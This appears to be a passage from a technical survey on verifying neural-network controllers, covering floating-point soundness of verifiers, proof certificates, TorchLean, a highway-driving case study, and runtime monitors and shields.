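None of these invariants came from a general-purpose language model. People derived the envelopes and the dosing rule, and training produced the neural certificates. An untrusted generator could still do much of that work. GPT-5 has already written control envelopes with KeYmaera X proofs, and the dosing rule is no harder than GPT-5's rectangle for predators and prey. A language model could also write the Rocq induction, since the kernel would reject a faulty proof. It could write the code that retrains a network after a failed check, because the verifier checks the new weights anyway. When a verifier returns a state such as p = 8, a model could suggest the narrower invariant 0 < p < 6.

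An envelope can allow too much or too little. If it allows too much, its safety proof fails, which shows that the envelope is at fault. The proof succeeds for an envelope that allows too little, but the network then fails the check. For example, an envelope that permits the braking car only full braking is safe, but every useful driver violates it. An engineer might then spend weeks retraining a good network, so it makes sense to test a proposed envelope on ordinary driving first.

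A language model's output can't replace the network check, because the check covers every state in the invariant and its result depends on all the weights together. A language model could help write a faster verifier, but that verifier would belong to the trusted base and need the same scrutiny as any other.

The plant model and the limits have to come from people who know the plant. Neither Marabou nor Rocq would have rejected the certificate if a language model had left out the fact that vancomycin usually goes into a vein, though it might well have included it.

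## Whether the proof covers the network as it runs

A network verifier is a program, so a bug can make it approve an unsafe network. Even a correct proof about the network as a mathematical formula may not cover the network as it runs, because the car's computer rounds numbers and so calculates slightly different outputs. These two problems need different remedies.

### Rounding and the order of addition

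Most verifiers treat a network's weights and outputs as exact numbers. The computer that runs the network usually stores each number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, the exact sum of 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴), 1 and −16,777,216 is 1, but a computer may get a different answer:

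- If it first adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result should be 16,777,217, which the 32-bit format can't represent. The computer rounds it back to 16,777,216, and adding the third number gives 0.
- If it first adds the two large numbers, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

With 64-bit numbers both orders give 1, but the same thing happens there with 2⁵³.

Every neuron adds up many products, and fast hardware splits these sums among parallel units. The order of addition can differ between two chips or two library versions, and sometimes between two runs on the same machine.

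Rounding matters when a proof leaves no room for error. In the one-neuron car example, the network sets the velocity to 1 − 0.5p, where p is the car's position, and the car holds that velocity for three seconds. The invariant is 0 < p < 6. Suppose the car is at 5.9999999. The nearest 32-bit number is 6, so the network receives 6 and outputs −2, and three seconds later the car is at −0.0000001. With exact arithmetic it would have ended up just above zero. An overshoot this small is harmless, but it makes the theorem false for the program that runs, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't limit the error in a larger network.

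Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can compute, whatever order the hardware adds in. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. For example, interval analysis, which replaces each number with a range, can be used to bound the sum of 1 and two large numbers that cancel. If it adds the large numbers first, it concludes that the sum is exactly 1, but a machine that first adds 1 to one of the large numbers can lose the 1 to rounding and get 0. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it still bounds only the exact output.

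Szász and colleagues then built networks that detect which machine they are running on. A sum like the one above can be 1 on one machine and 0 on another, so later layers can use it to turn on a hidden behaviour. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. The attacker has to choose the weights and know something about the target machine, so the main risk is a network from an untrusted supplier.

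Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied image classification networks, both ordinary ones and ones with altered weights. A certifier approves an image if no other image within a given distance would get a different label. The certifier has a correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions.

For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search for counterexamples to the certificates for the test images found none.

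Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the large numbers leave fewer digits for the original values. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. Similar changes to two other networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates.

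### Margins, rounding analysis and fixed environments

The simplest remedy is a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. For the car, the interval from 0.2 to 5.5 is also an invariant, and from any point in it the next position is between 0.25 and 2.9. An error in the velocity changes the next position by at most three times that error, so the proof still holds for any velocity error up to about 0.016. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are thousands of times smaller for a network this simple. The standard error bound for a sum holds for every order of addition, so a margin based on it also covers hardware that changes the order.

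Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding error in image classifiers. It requires the winning label's score to exceed every other score by enough to cover both the change in the image and a proved bound on the rounding error. It rejects every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, and it loses few valid ones on all but one of the tested networks. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

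Margins are harder to use when a network chooses from a fixed list of actions, as the ACAS Xu networks do. If two actions have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change the choice, for example from a left turn to a right turn. The proof then has to show that both actions are safe wherever their scores are that close.

A verifier can instead allow for rounding at each operation as it calculates its bounds. The result is sound if the analysis covers every order in which the hardware may perform the operations, but the allowances can add up and make the bounds too loose to be useful. In Murray's comparison, a verifier of this kind, ERAN's GPUPoly, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks at 32-bit precision.

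A third option is to fix the chip, the software versions and the order of operations, so that the network always computes the same function. If the network has few possible inputs, a verifier can run it on all of them. Bak and Tran's method for ACAS Xu does this on a grid, so rounding would not be a problem if the runs used the aircraft's own software and hardware. But the certificate would no longer apply after the next library update. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order unless they overflow.

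### Wrong verdicts from network verifiers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports errors in the verifiers themselves. The competition's main track had 3,373 test cases, and 8 of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. Incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts.

| Tool | Cases solved | Incorrect results |
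|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

Agate's developer mentions a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Such errors are fairly harmless in a certifier, because anyone who runs the network on the supposed counterexample will notice the mistake. Reporting an unsafe network as safe is the dangerous error, and the error counts don't separate the two kinds.

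Five tools had no incorrect results. One was vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code and which came second overall.

A clean record is only weak evidence of soundness, though. Nobody knows the right answer for most test cases, so a false "safe" usually counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox can report "safe" after a search that finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof, yet the tool has only two errors on record. Two of the benchmarks test soundness more directly. In one, the organisers know every answer in advance. In the other, some networks have counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

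The competition also changed how it handles rounding. It used to accept counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran the networks in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample now counts against another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly in that environment.

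### Making the verifier prove its answer

A certifier can treat the verifier as another untrusted generator and require a proof log with every "unsat", as with an SMT solver.

The proof for a ReLU network is a tree. Each branching point splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular neuron passes its input on unchanged and one where it outputs zero. Once a branch has fixed the case for enough neurons, combining linear inequalities gives a contradiction, and the leaf at the end of the branch records how to combine them.

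The car with two neurons needs only one split. Its second neuron outputs r = max(0, p − 4), its next position is n = 3 − 0.5p + 1.5r, and the claim is that n is positive for every p between 2 and 6. The verifier looks for a case where n is zero or less. In the branch where the second neuron passes its input on, p is at least 4 and r equals p − 4. The leaf for that branch consists of the four multipliers in the last column:

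| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ 0 | The violation being sought | 1 |
| −p ≤ −4 | The branch | 1 |
| −n − 0.5p + 1.5r ≤ −3 | The formula for n | 1 |
| p − r ≤ 4 | The neuron passing its input on | 1.5 |

Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results cancels all the variables on the left. The right side is 0 − 4 − 3 + 6, which gives 0 ≤ −1. This is impossible, so the branch contains no violation. In the other branch r is 0 and p is at most 4, so n is at least 1.

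A solver has to find the multipliers, but the checker can verify them using only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists three conditions for such a leaf: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right side is below zero. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear inequalities contradict each other. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities come from the actual network and that every split covers both cases, since a faulty verifier could otherwise leave out the branch with the crash.

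Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to the verifier Marabou, which reported "unsat" for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 each. Producing them added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took considerably less time than solving the query.

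The check failed at 77 leaves across 16 of the queries, probably because of rounding in Marabou. Isac and colleagues sent those leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed each one as "unsat" in under 20 seconds. So Marabou's verdicts were correct despite the faulty proofs. This also suggests that a fast verifier could do most of the search and a slower exact solver could repair the few bad leaves.

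Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the simplification remained in the trusted base. Isac and colleagues also had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, because they could not yet produce proofs for them. Proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

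*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out another weakness, which is that Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. They proved that if the multipliers at a leaf pass the check, the leaf's constraints have no solution. They also proved some facts about the splits and the intermediate bounds, but not yet that the whole checker is correct. The new checker is slower than the original.

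More recent work tries to make the proofs smaller and easier to exchange. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to shrink Marabou's proofs, which include many intermediate bounds as well as the leaves. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a proof format, based on exact fractions, that any solver could produce. The organisers of the verification competition hope eventually to require a proof with every "unsat".

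Even if Vancomycert replaced its Marabou axioms with proof trees, its theorem would still apply only to the network in exact arithmetic, because those proofs don't account for rounding in the deployed controller.

### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems inside Lean. The user defines the network once, in a notation similar to that of the PyTorch library, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations. TorchLean uses this same graph to run the network, calculate bounds and state theorems. Normally, a network has to be exported to a different format before a verifier can read it, and the exported version may differ from the original.

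TorchLean can evaluate the graph with exact numbers, ranges or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel can't check statements about the computer's own floating-point operations, so TorchLean includes IEEE32Exec, which defines 32-bit arithmetic in Lean at the level of individual bits.

An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can supply bounds for each operation in the graph. Lean recalculates them one at a time and rejects the certificate if they don't match. It also checks the splits. For example, it rejects a certificate that treats a neuron as always passing its input on when that input ranges from −1 to 2.

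TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of the manual, separates what Lean proves from what it only checks or assumes. Together with the paper, it gives this picture:

| Part | What Lean proves | What remains in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into a graph | For supported networks, the graph computes the same function as the definition. | Scripts that import networks or weights from other software |
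| Bounds | For a list of basic operations, including linear layers and ReLU, the calculated ranges contain the graph's true values. | The computer's own floating-point arithmetic, when a check uses it for speed |
| 32-bit arithmetic | The core operations of IEEE32Exec give the exact result, correctly rounded, unless a number overflows or is invalid. | The assumption that the real processor behaves in the same way, and all code for graphics cards |
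| Outside certificates | For supported operations, bounds that pass Lean's recalculation contain the true values. | Results whose calculation the certificate leaves out, so that Lean can check only their structure |

Lean's kernel and the plant equations are also in the trusted base. The manual warns that some of TorchLean's bounds, especially for functions such as exponentials, are unproven heuristics. TorchLean's certificate checks also allow a small tolerance for numbers that other software has written as decimals. An imported bound could therefore be slightly too tight, so continuing the proof with Lean's recalculated bounds is safer than using the imported ones.

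In the paper's controller example, software outside Lean first trains a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function. A second stage searches for states that break the stability condition and adjusts both networks. Lean can then check bounds on the Lyapunov function and its rate of change over a whole region.

George and colleagues ran a small version of the second stage, with ten candidate states and one search step. It took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. Nine of the ten candidates had a positive loss in Python and seven in TorchLean. In a search like this, a positive loss normally marks a state that breaks the condition, so the controller still needs work. TorchLean also proved that the loss is at most about 0.187 throughout a small box of states, but proving stability there would normally require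 an upper bound of zero or below. The example therefore demonstrates the workflow but does not produce a finished certificate. According to the manual, the controller workflows also still rely on explicit assumptions about outside results.

TorchLean's bounds are also weaker than those of specialised tools. Lean verified 6 of 30 cases with a small image network. An outside program using a stronger method found bounds that would be enough to verify 13, but those cases count as proved only once Lean has checked the bounds. For now, it seems most practical to use IEEE32Exec as a reference for selected inputs and cover the rest with a margin.

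### Four checks for an assessor

Someone judging a certificate has to establish that the network in the proof is the one the machine runs. Starting with the easiest check makes sense, because a mismatch there makes the later checks pointless.

1. **Same weights.** Compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that the verifier read with one of the file on the machine. They will differ if somebody retrained the network after the proof, but also if deployment software compressed the weights or merged layers. In that case the proof has to be repeated for the new file, or somebody has to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs.

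2. **Same preprocessing.** Networks usually receive scaled inputs. If training divided the gap to the lorry by 100 but the car's software divides it by 50, the network treats 40 metres as 80 and brakes too late. The assessor should also compare the order of the inputs, their units, and what happens to values outside the expected range. George and colleagues warn that mistakes of this kind often cause no error message, because the numbers still have the right format.

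3. **Same arithmetic.** Find out the number format, the processor and the library versions, and whether the order of additions can vary. Then compare a proved bound on the rounding error with the margin in the proof. If the proof has no margin, it covers only the exact network. Unusually large weights that cancel each other out, as in Murray's altered networks, are a reason to reject a network or ask for an explanation.

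4. **Same action decoding.** Other code turns the network's outputs into an action. In the ACAS Xu networks, the lowest score determines the advisory, so a program that picks the highest would give the worst advice while every proof about the scores remained true. The proof also has to match how the software breaks ties, limits extreme values and converts units. A good final test is to feed recorded sensor readings to the complete controller on its real hardware and compare each action with the one that the model in the proof predicts.

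## A neural highway driver checked against a proved invariant

Prebet and colleagues applied the whole procedure to one small problem, from a written specification to a verdict on a trained network. They checked two networks, and both failed. The problem comes from the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods, which gave participants a specification, a highway simulator and some trained networks.

Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane, and a network controls the rear car. The network's inputs are the positions and speeds of the rear car and up to four others. Its three outputs stand for braking, idling (keeping the current speed) and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest output. The safety property is that the centres of the two cars are always at least a car length apart.

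### Deriving the invariant

The invariant compares the places where the two cars would stop if both braked. Let v be the speed of the network's car and b the deceleration that its brakes always achieve, so that it would stop v²/2b further on. The front car has speed u and can brake at up to c, so it might stop only u²/2c further on. If D is the distance between the centres and L is the length of a car, the cars stop without touching when

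D > L + v²/2b − u²/2c.

Suppose b and c are both 5 metres per second squared, the network's car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the front car is travelling at 10 metres per second. The network's car needs 40 metres to stop and the front car needs 10, so D must exceed the car length plus 30 metres. If the network's car were guaranteed to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 50 metres to stop, and D would have to exceed the car length plus 40 metres.

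While the rear car brakes at b, its stopping point doesn't move. The front car's stopping point stays in place if it brakes at c and moves forward if it does anything else. So once the condition holds, it stays true while the rear car brakes. The condition also rules out a collision while the cars are still moving, provided b is no greater than c. At the moment of contact D would equal L, so the condition would require v to be less than u, and a slower car can't run into the one ahead of it.

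As in VerSAILLE's car-following example, the car may idle or accelerate only if it could still stop in time by braking from the next reading on. Let T be the longest time between readings, a the acceleration that results from the network's action, and s = vT + aT²/2 the distance covered before the next reading. The total stopping distance is then v²/2b plus an extra term:

(1 + a/b) × s.

The 1 accounts for the distance covered before braking begins, and a/b accounts for the longer braking distance from the new speed. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, describe experiments on the same problem with a reaction time of one second. With that value of T and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the two cars in the example need these distances:

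| Action | Extra term | D must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | None | L + 30 metres |
| Idle | 20 metres | L + 50 metres |
| Accelerate | 45 metres | L + 75 metres |

Braking has no extra term because the car is already braking, as it would have to at the next reading. At L + 60 metres the car may brake or idle, and at L + 40 metres it must brake. These rules form the control envelope.

The last row matches the specification's suggested safe distance, which comes from a published model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under one of the rules that Bombarda and colleagues tested, the car brakes whenever it is closer than this, whatever the network chose. The envelope is less strict because it lets the car idle between 50 and 75 metres.

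### What KeYmaera X proved

The theorem is that if the cars start with the condition satisfied and the network's car always takes an action in the envelope, they never collide, however long they drive. It holds for all values of the constants that meet a few basic requirements, such as b ≤ c. The front car may change its acceleration within its limits at any moment. Readings may come at irregular intervals of up to T, and the braking force may vary as long as it never drops below b. The full invariant uses the time left until the next reading instead of T, because it must also hold between readings.

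KeYmaera X also proved the reverse case, in which the other car might hit the network's car from behind. Prebet and colleagues reduced this to the first case by measuring positions from an imaginary point that moves at the speed limit. Suppose the limit is 40 metres per second, the network's car is travelling at 20 and the car behind it at 30. If both accelerate at 5, the network's car falls 40 metres behind the point before it reaches the limit, and the rear car falls 10 metres behind. The rear car therefore gains 30 metres on the network's car, which needs a lead of L + 30.

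The eight proofs took about three minutes of computer time in total. The longest took 105 seconds and justified a simpler condition for the network verifier. The original condition includes clocks and current accelerations, which the network doesn't receive. The proof shows that a formula without them is equivalent, assuming that the software around the network turns its outputs into the right accelerations.

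People wrote the invariant and the envelope. A language model would take over this step, using the equations of motion and the safety property to propose the stopping condition, the rule for each action and perhaps the KeYmaera X script. GPT-5 has done something similar for a train with the same stopping distance. If the model added the distance s but left out the extra distance the car needs to lose the speed it gained, it would allow acceleration from L + 52.5 metres instead of L + 75, and the proof would fail. This would be an easy test of whether a language model can find invariants, since the specification already contains most of the formula.

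### The first network

Prebet and colleagues trained the first network, which had two layers of 256 ReLUs, in the challenge's simulator, highway-env. The network drove 1,000 test runs in the default setting without a crash.

They then used N³V to search the invariant for states where the network's action is outside the envelope, which is the check the VerSAILLE theorem requires. The search covered two cars, took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of counterexamples.

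Not all of these states lead to a crash, because the front car may not brake as hard as it can. So Prebet and colleagues started the simulator from a representative state in each region. With the default front car they found 538 crashes, all of which the network could have avoided by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop, they found 3,593.

A separate test used 1,000 starting states drawn from inside the invariant, where safe driving is always possible. The network drove alone, with a monitor that overrides unsafe actions, and with a shield that limits it to safe ones. In the runs with a braking front car, the network's car could brake only at the guaranteed rate b.

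| Front car | Controller | Crashes in 1,000 runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Network alone | 0 | 17.63 |
| Default | With monitor | 0 | 16.72 |
| Default | With shield | 0 | 17.63 |
| Braking | Network alone | 996 | 5.44 |
| Braking | With monitor | 0 | 16.47 |
| Braking | With shield | 0 | 16.47 |

The reward is the score the network learned to maximise in training. In the default setting, the shield did not reduce the reward, and the monitor reduced it by about 5 per cent.

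Prebet and colleagues blame the training for the failures. The simulator moves the other cars according to the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study traffic jams. These cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power, although the specification allows for less. It seems to have started its runs from only a small part of the permitted states.

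### The retrained network

They changed the training for the second network so that about 80 per cent of the runs started inside the invariant and the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. To simplify the task, they fixed the braking deceleration at 5 metres per second squared for both cars. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the time to list all the counterexamples can grow exponentially with the network's size.

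This network didn't crash in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but N³V found 11,059 regions of counterexamples in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes with the default front car and 8,713 with a braking front car.

These figures don't show that the second network is worse than the first, because the number of regions depends on how N³V divides up the states, and the second check covered up to five cars instead of two. The second check still left out some traffic, because it assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it.

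### What the test runs missed

A thousand independent runs without a crash are good evidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such runs end in a crash. But this applies only to runs with the same mix of starting states and the same behaviour by other cars. Changing the front car's behaviour raised the first network's crash rate from zero to 99.6 per cent.

The second network's test had already included braking cars, so the difference there was in the starting states. The simulator rarely produces starting states inside the invariant at its normal traffic density, so Prebet and colleagues had reduced the density to get enough of them. This probably left few starts with cars close together. N³V covers every state that meets its assumptions, including states the simulator would rarely generate.

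However, the check doesn't show how often the network would crash on a real road. The 11,059 regions might make up a small part of the invariant, and ordinary traffic might rarely enter them. Estimating the crash rate would take driving data as well as the regions. A certifier can refuse the certificate without that estimate, since a single real counterexample is enough.

A network can also avoid crashes by driving slowly. Bombarda and colleagues ran one of the networks supplied with the challenge 50 times in a single lane, for 100 simulated seconds each, and saw no crashes. The network averaged less than 10 metres per second and slowed to a stop when no car was in view.

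### Where the simulator departed from the model

Prebet and colleagues could not check the supplied networks against their proof because the actions meant different things in the specification and the simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" reduced the target to 15 and the car sped up. Likewise, "accelerate" could slow it down. The envelope always allows braking, so a proof based on it would be worthless for these networks. The first network in the study was therefore newly trained, with actions that set the acceleration directly.

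The new setting expects a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but it also accepts a list of actions without an error message and then produces actions evenly spaced between the first two entries. Someone who entered −5, 0 and 5 would get −5, −2.5 and 0, so the car could never accelerate.

Prebet and colleagues found another discrepancy when they replayed the second network's crashes with the car braking from the start. According to the theorem, braking should have prevented every crash, but the car still crashed in 181 cases with the default front car and in 40 with a front car that braked.

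The cause was the simulator's time steps. A real car slows continuously, but a simulator may move it at a constant speed for a tenth of a second, then reduce the speed and repeat, so the simulated car travels slightly too far in every step. At ten steps per second, the car in the earlier example takes 41 metres to stop instead of 40, and the front car takes 10.5 instead of 10. The distance between them shrinks by 30.5 metres instead of 30, so starting L + 30.3 metres apart is safe in the model but leads to a crash in the simulator. At 100 steps per second, the distance shrinks by only 30.05 metres, and the crash disappears. Prebet and colleagues call these "Euler crashes", after the approximation method. Finer steps removed the braking car's crashes, but almost all of the crashes that the network had caused remained.

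The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. It reports other cars only up to 200 metres away, which, as Bombarda and colleagues point out, may be less than the safe distance. If a car travelling at 40 metres per second takes a reading once a second, a stationary car just out of range at one reading is about 160 metres away at the next. Stopping takes 160 metres plus the car length, so the moving car is already outside the invariant when it first detects the obstacle. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this situation.

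### Changing the model or the simulator

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty throughout. They ask whether this was justified, or whether they should have built a different KeYmaera X model instead of changing the network's actions. They conclude that the specification supported their choice, but note that other projects may not have one.

Someone has to compare the model with measurements to find out whether it matches a real car, because a specification can settle only what the challenge meant. The relevant criterion is reachset conformance, which requires that at every moment the behaviours the model allows include everything the real system might do. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this is necessary and sufficient for carrying safety properties over from the model to the system. Measurements can refute conformance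 but not prove it, because they cover only finitely many cases.

A model that predicts well on average can still fail this test. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that the usual ways of fitting a model minimise the average error without limiting the largest one. The Intelligent Driver Model may describe ordinary traffic well and still be unsuitable for a safety proof, because it leaves out emergency stops.

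The discrepancies in the highway study call for different evidence:

- The time steps need no road data. The exact solution of the equations is known, and the simulator approaches it as the steps get shorter, so the simulator should change.
- The meaning of "brake" depends on the car that will use the network. If its software accepts target speeds, the model is the one that has to change. The proof would then have to include the target speed as part of the state, and it could no longer treat "brake" as always safe.
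- For the front car, one recorded emergency stop is enough to show that the simulator is too mild. A thousand hours of traffic without one would not show that the model is too harsh.
- The guaranteed deceleration b has to come from tests of the brakes, including worn and wet ones.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) ran eight such tests on a real car brake, with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. The hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond to a command, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 2.8 metres in that time. The highway model assumes that braking takes effect immediately, so its safe distances would need to be at least 2.8 metres longer at that speed.

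They then gave their brake model just enough uncertainty to cover every measurement from six of the tests, and it also covered the other two. Their theorem puts the average chance that the model covers a new test of the same kind at no less than

1 − (number of fitted parameters) / (number of tests + 1).

With six tests and six fitted limits on the uncertainty, this guarantees a chance of only one in seven, although the true chance may be much higher. A guarantee of 99 per cent would need 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for practical use. All eight used the same brake command, so the guarantee would not extend to gentler or harder braking.

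When a mathematical model and a detailed simulator disagree, it isn't always necessary to decide which is right. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the difference between the two and treat it as a bounded disturbance that the controller must withstand. For the highway car, this method could handle the half-metre error from the time steps. It would not help with a "brake" that speeds the car up, because a disturbance that large would leave the car with no action certain to slow it down. The resulting guarantee applies to the simulator, so somebody would still have to compare the simulator with the road.

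## Guarding a controller at run time

A network that fails the safety check can still drive safely if other software blocks its unsafe actions. Prebet and colleagues' two highway networks both failed the check, but the first had no crashes in the runs where software enforced the control envelope. The envelope determines which actions to block, so blocking them requires no second theorem about the plant.

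### From the envelope to a formula

For the braking car, the envelope's condition on a proposed acceleration a is already a formula that a computer can check at each reading. The car must still be able to stop if it brakes fully from the next reading on, at most T seconds later:

(v + aT)² ≤ 2b(d − vT − aT²/2).

This assumes the car is still moving at the next reading, so a car that stops sooner needs a separate case. Evaluating the formula takes a few multiplications and one comparison.

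Mitsch and Platzer (2016) show in *ModelPlex* how to derive such formulas automatically. They write the envelope as a small program, such as "pick any acceleration, continue only if the car could still stop, and reset the clock". They then ask whether some run of this program leads from the values before the controller acted to the values afterwards. Proof steps remove the program piece by piece until only arithmetic remains. A choice between two branches becomes an "or", a test becomes a condition, and the controller's actual acceleration replaces "pick any acceleration". KeYmaera X performs the steps, so the formula comes with a proof that the envelope allows every action that satisfies it.

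The derivation happens once, in advance. For four controllers, it took between 0.3 and 23 seconds and produced formulas with 12 to 163 operations. Writing the formulas by hand can easily lead to mistakes. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, a water tank, the program resets a clock to zero before the water flows. Someone writing the check by hand might copy "time = 0" into it, which would be wrong because the clock has advanced by the time the check runs.

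The check has to come before the action takes effect. A test of the safety property would fail only after the car had hit the lorry. Testing whether the car is still inside the invariant is also too late, because once the car has left it, no proof guarantees that braking will be enough.

### Monitors and shields

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, generate a program that runs around an untrusted controller. It first confirms that the system is in a permitted starting state, then repeats these steps:

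1. Let the controller propose an action for the current sensor readings.
2. Evaluate the formula for that state and action.
3. Carry out the action if the formula is true, and a fallback action otherwise.
4. Read the sensors again.
5. Test whether the new readings fit the plant model, and raise an alarm if they don't.

The fallback has to satisfy the formula from every state in the invariant. For the car, the fallback is full braking, a = −b. With this value, all the terms containing T cancel and leave v² ≤ 2bd, which is the invariant itself, so full braking always satisfies the formula.

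A monitor replaces a forbidden action with the fallback, while a shield picks the allowed action that the network rates highest. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared and a reading every half second. The network gives three actions these scores:

| Action | Network's score | Gap the action needs | Allowed at 45 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
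| Keep the current speed | 0.6 | 50 metres | No |
| Brake at 3 metres per second squared | 0.3 | 43.9 metres | Yes |
| Brake at 5 metres per second squared | 0.1 | 40 metres | Yes |

The monitor applies full braking, and the shield brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Both are safe, but the shield gives passengers a smoother ride. If the network outputs only one acceleration, there is no second choice, so a guard could instead apply the gentlest braking that satisfies the formula, about 2.4 metres per second squared here.

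Some authors use "shield" for both designs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one shield that lists the safe actions before the network chooses and another that acts after the choice. Shields can also work during training. In the experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), controllers restricted to safe actions during training did better than those shielded only after training.

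### What the guard takes for granted

Nothing has to be proved about the network because the guard checks each output before it reaches the brakes. Every action that reaches them either satisfies the formula or is the fallback, and both keep the car inside the invariant. The induction therefore holds for any network, even one that outputs random numbers. It also holds if somebody installs the wrong weights or rounding changes an output, since the guard tests the action the network actually proposed.

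The invariant, the envelope and the fallback still need proofs, and the formula needs correct inputs. A radar that overestimates distance makes the guard too permissive, so the largest possible error has to be subtracted from every reading. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

T must also be a true upper limit on the time between checks. Bohrer and colleagues' program clears unused memory after every cycle, because a clean-up at an unpredictable moment could delay the next check. It calculates with ranges of whole numbers instead of rounded decimals, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown, and it uses the fallback unless the comparison is true. A verified compiler translates the program into machine code. The trusted base still includes the sensor drivers, the arithmetic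 solver behind the safety proof, and whatever prevents the untrusted controller from overwriting the guard's memory.

The program was tested on a small robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up close to an obstacle, the guard took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short of it. The proof assumes correct sensor readings, but the robot's distance sensor typically detects only about 94 per cent of obstacles.

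### Testing the plant model in operation

The last step of the loop checks whether the plant behaves as predicted. If the guard commands full braking at 20 metres per second, the car should slow to 17.5 in half a second. A reading of 18.5 means the brakes are delivering 3 metres per second squared instead of 5.

Real measurements never match a model exactly, so an exact test would raise constant false alarms. One remedy is to include sensor errors and disturbances in the model before deriving the test. Bohrer and colleagues instead test only the facts that the safety proof uses. Their proof requires the robot to have enough distance left to keep its current speed until the next check. A robot that moves more slowly than ordered therefore raises no alarm, but an obstacle moving towards it can raise one.

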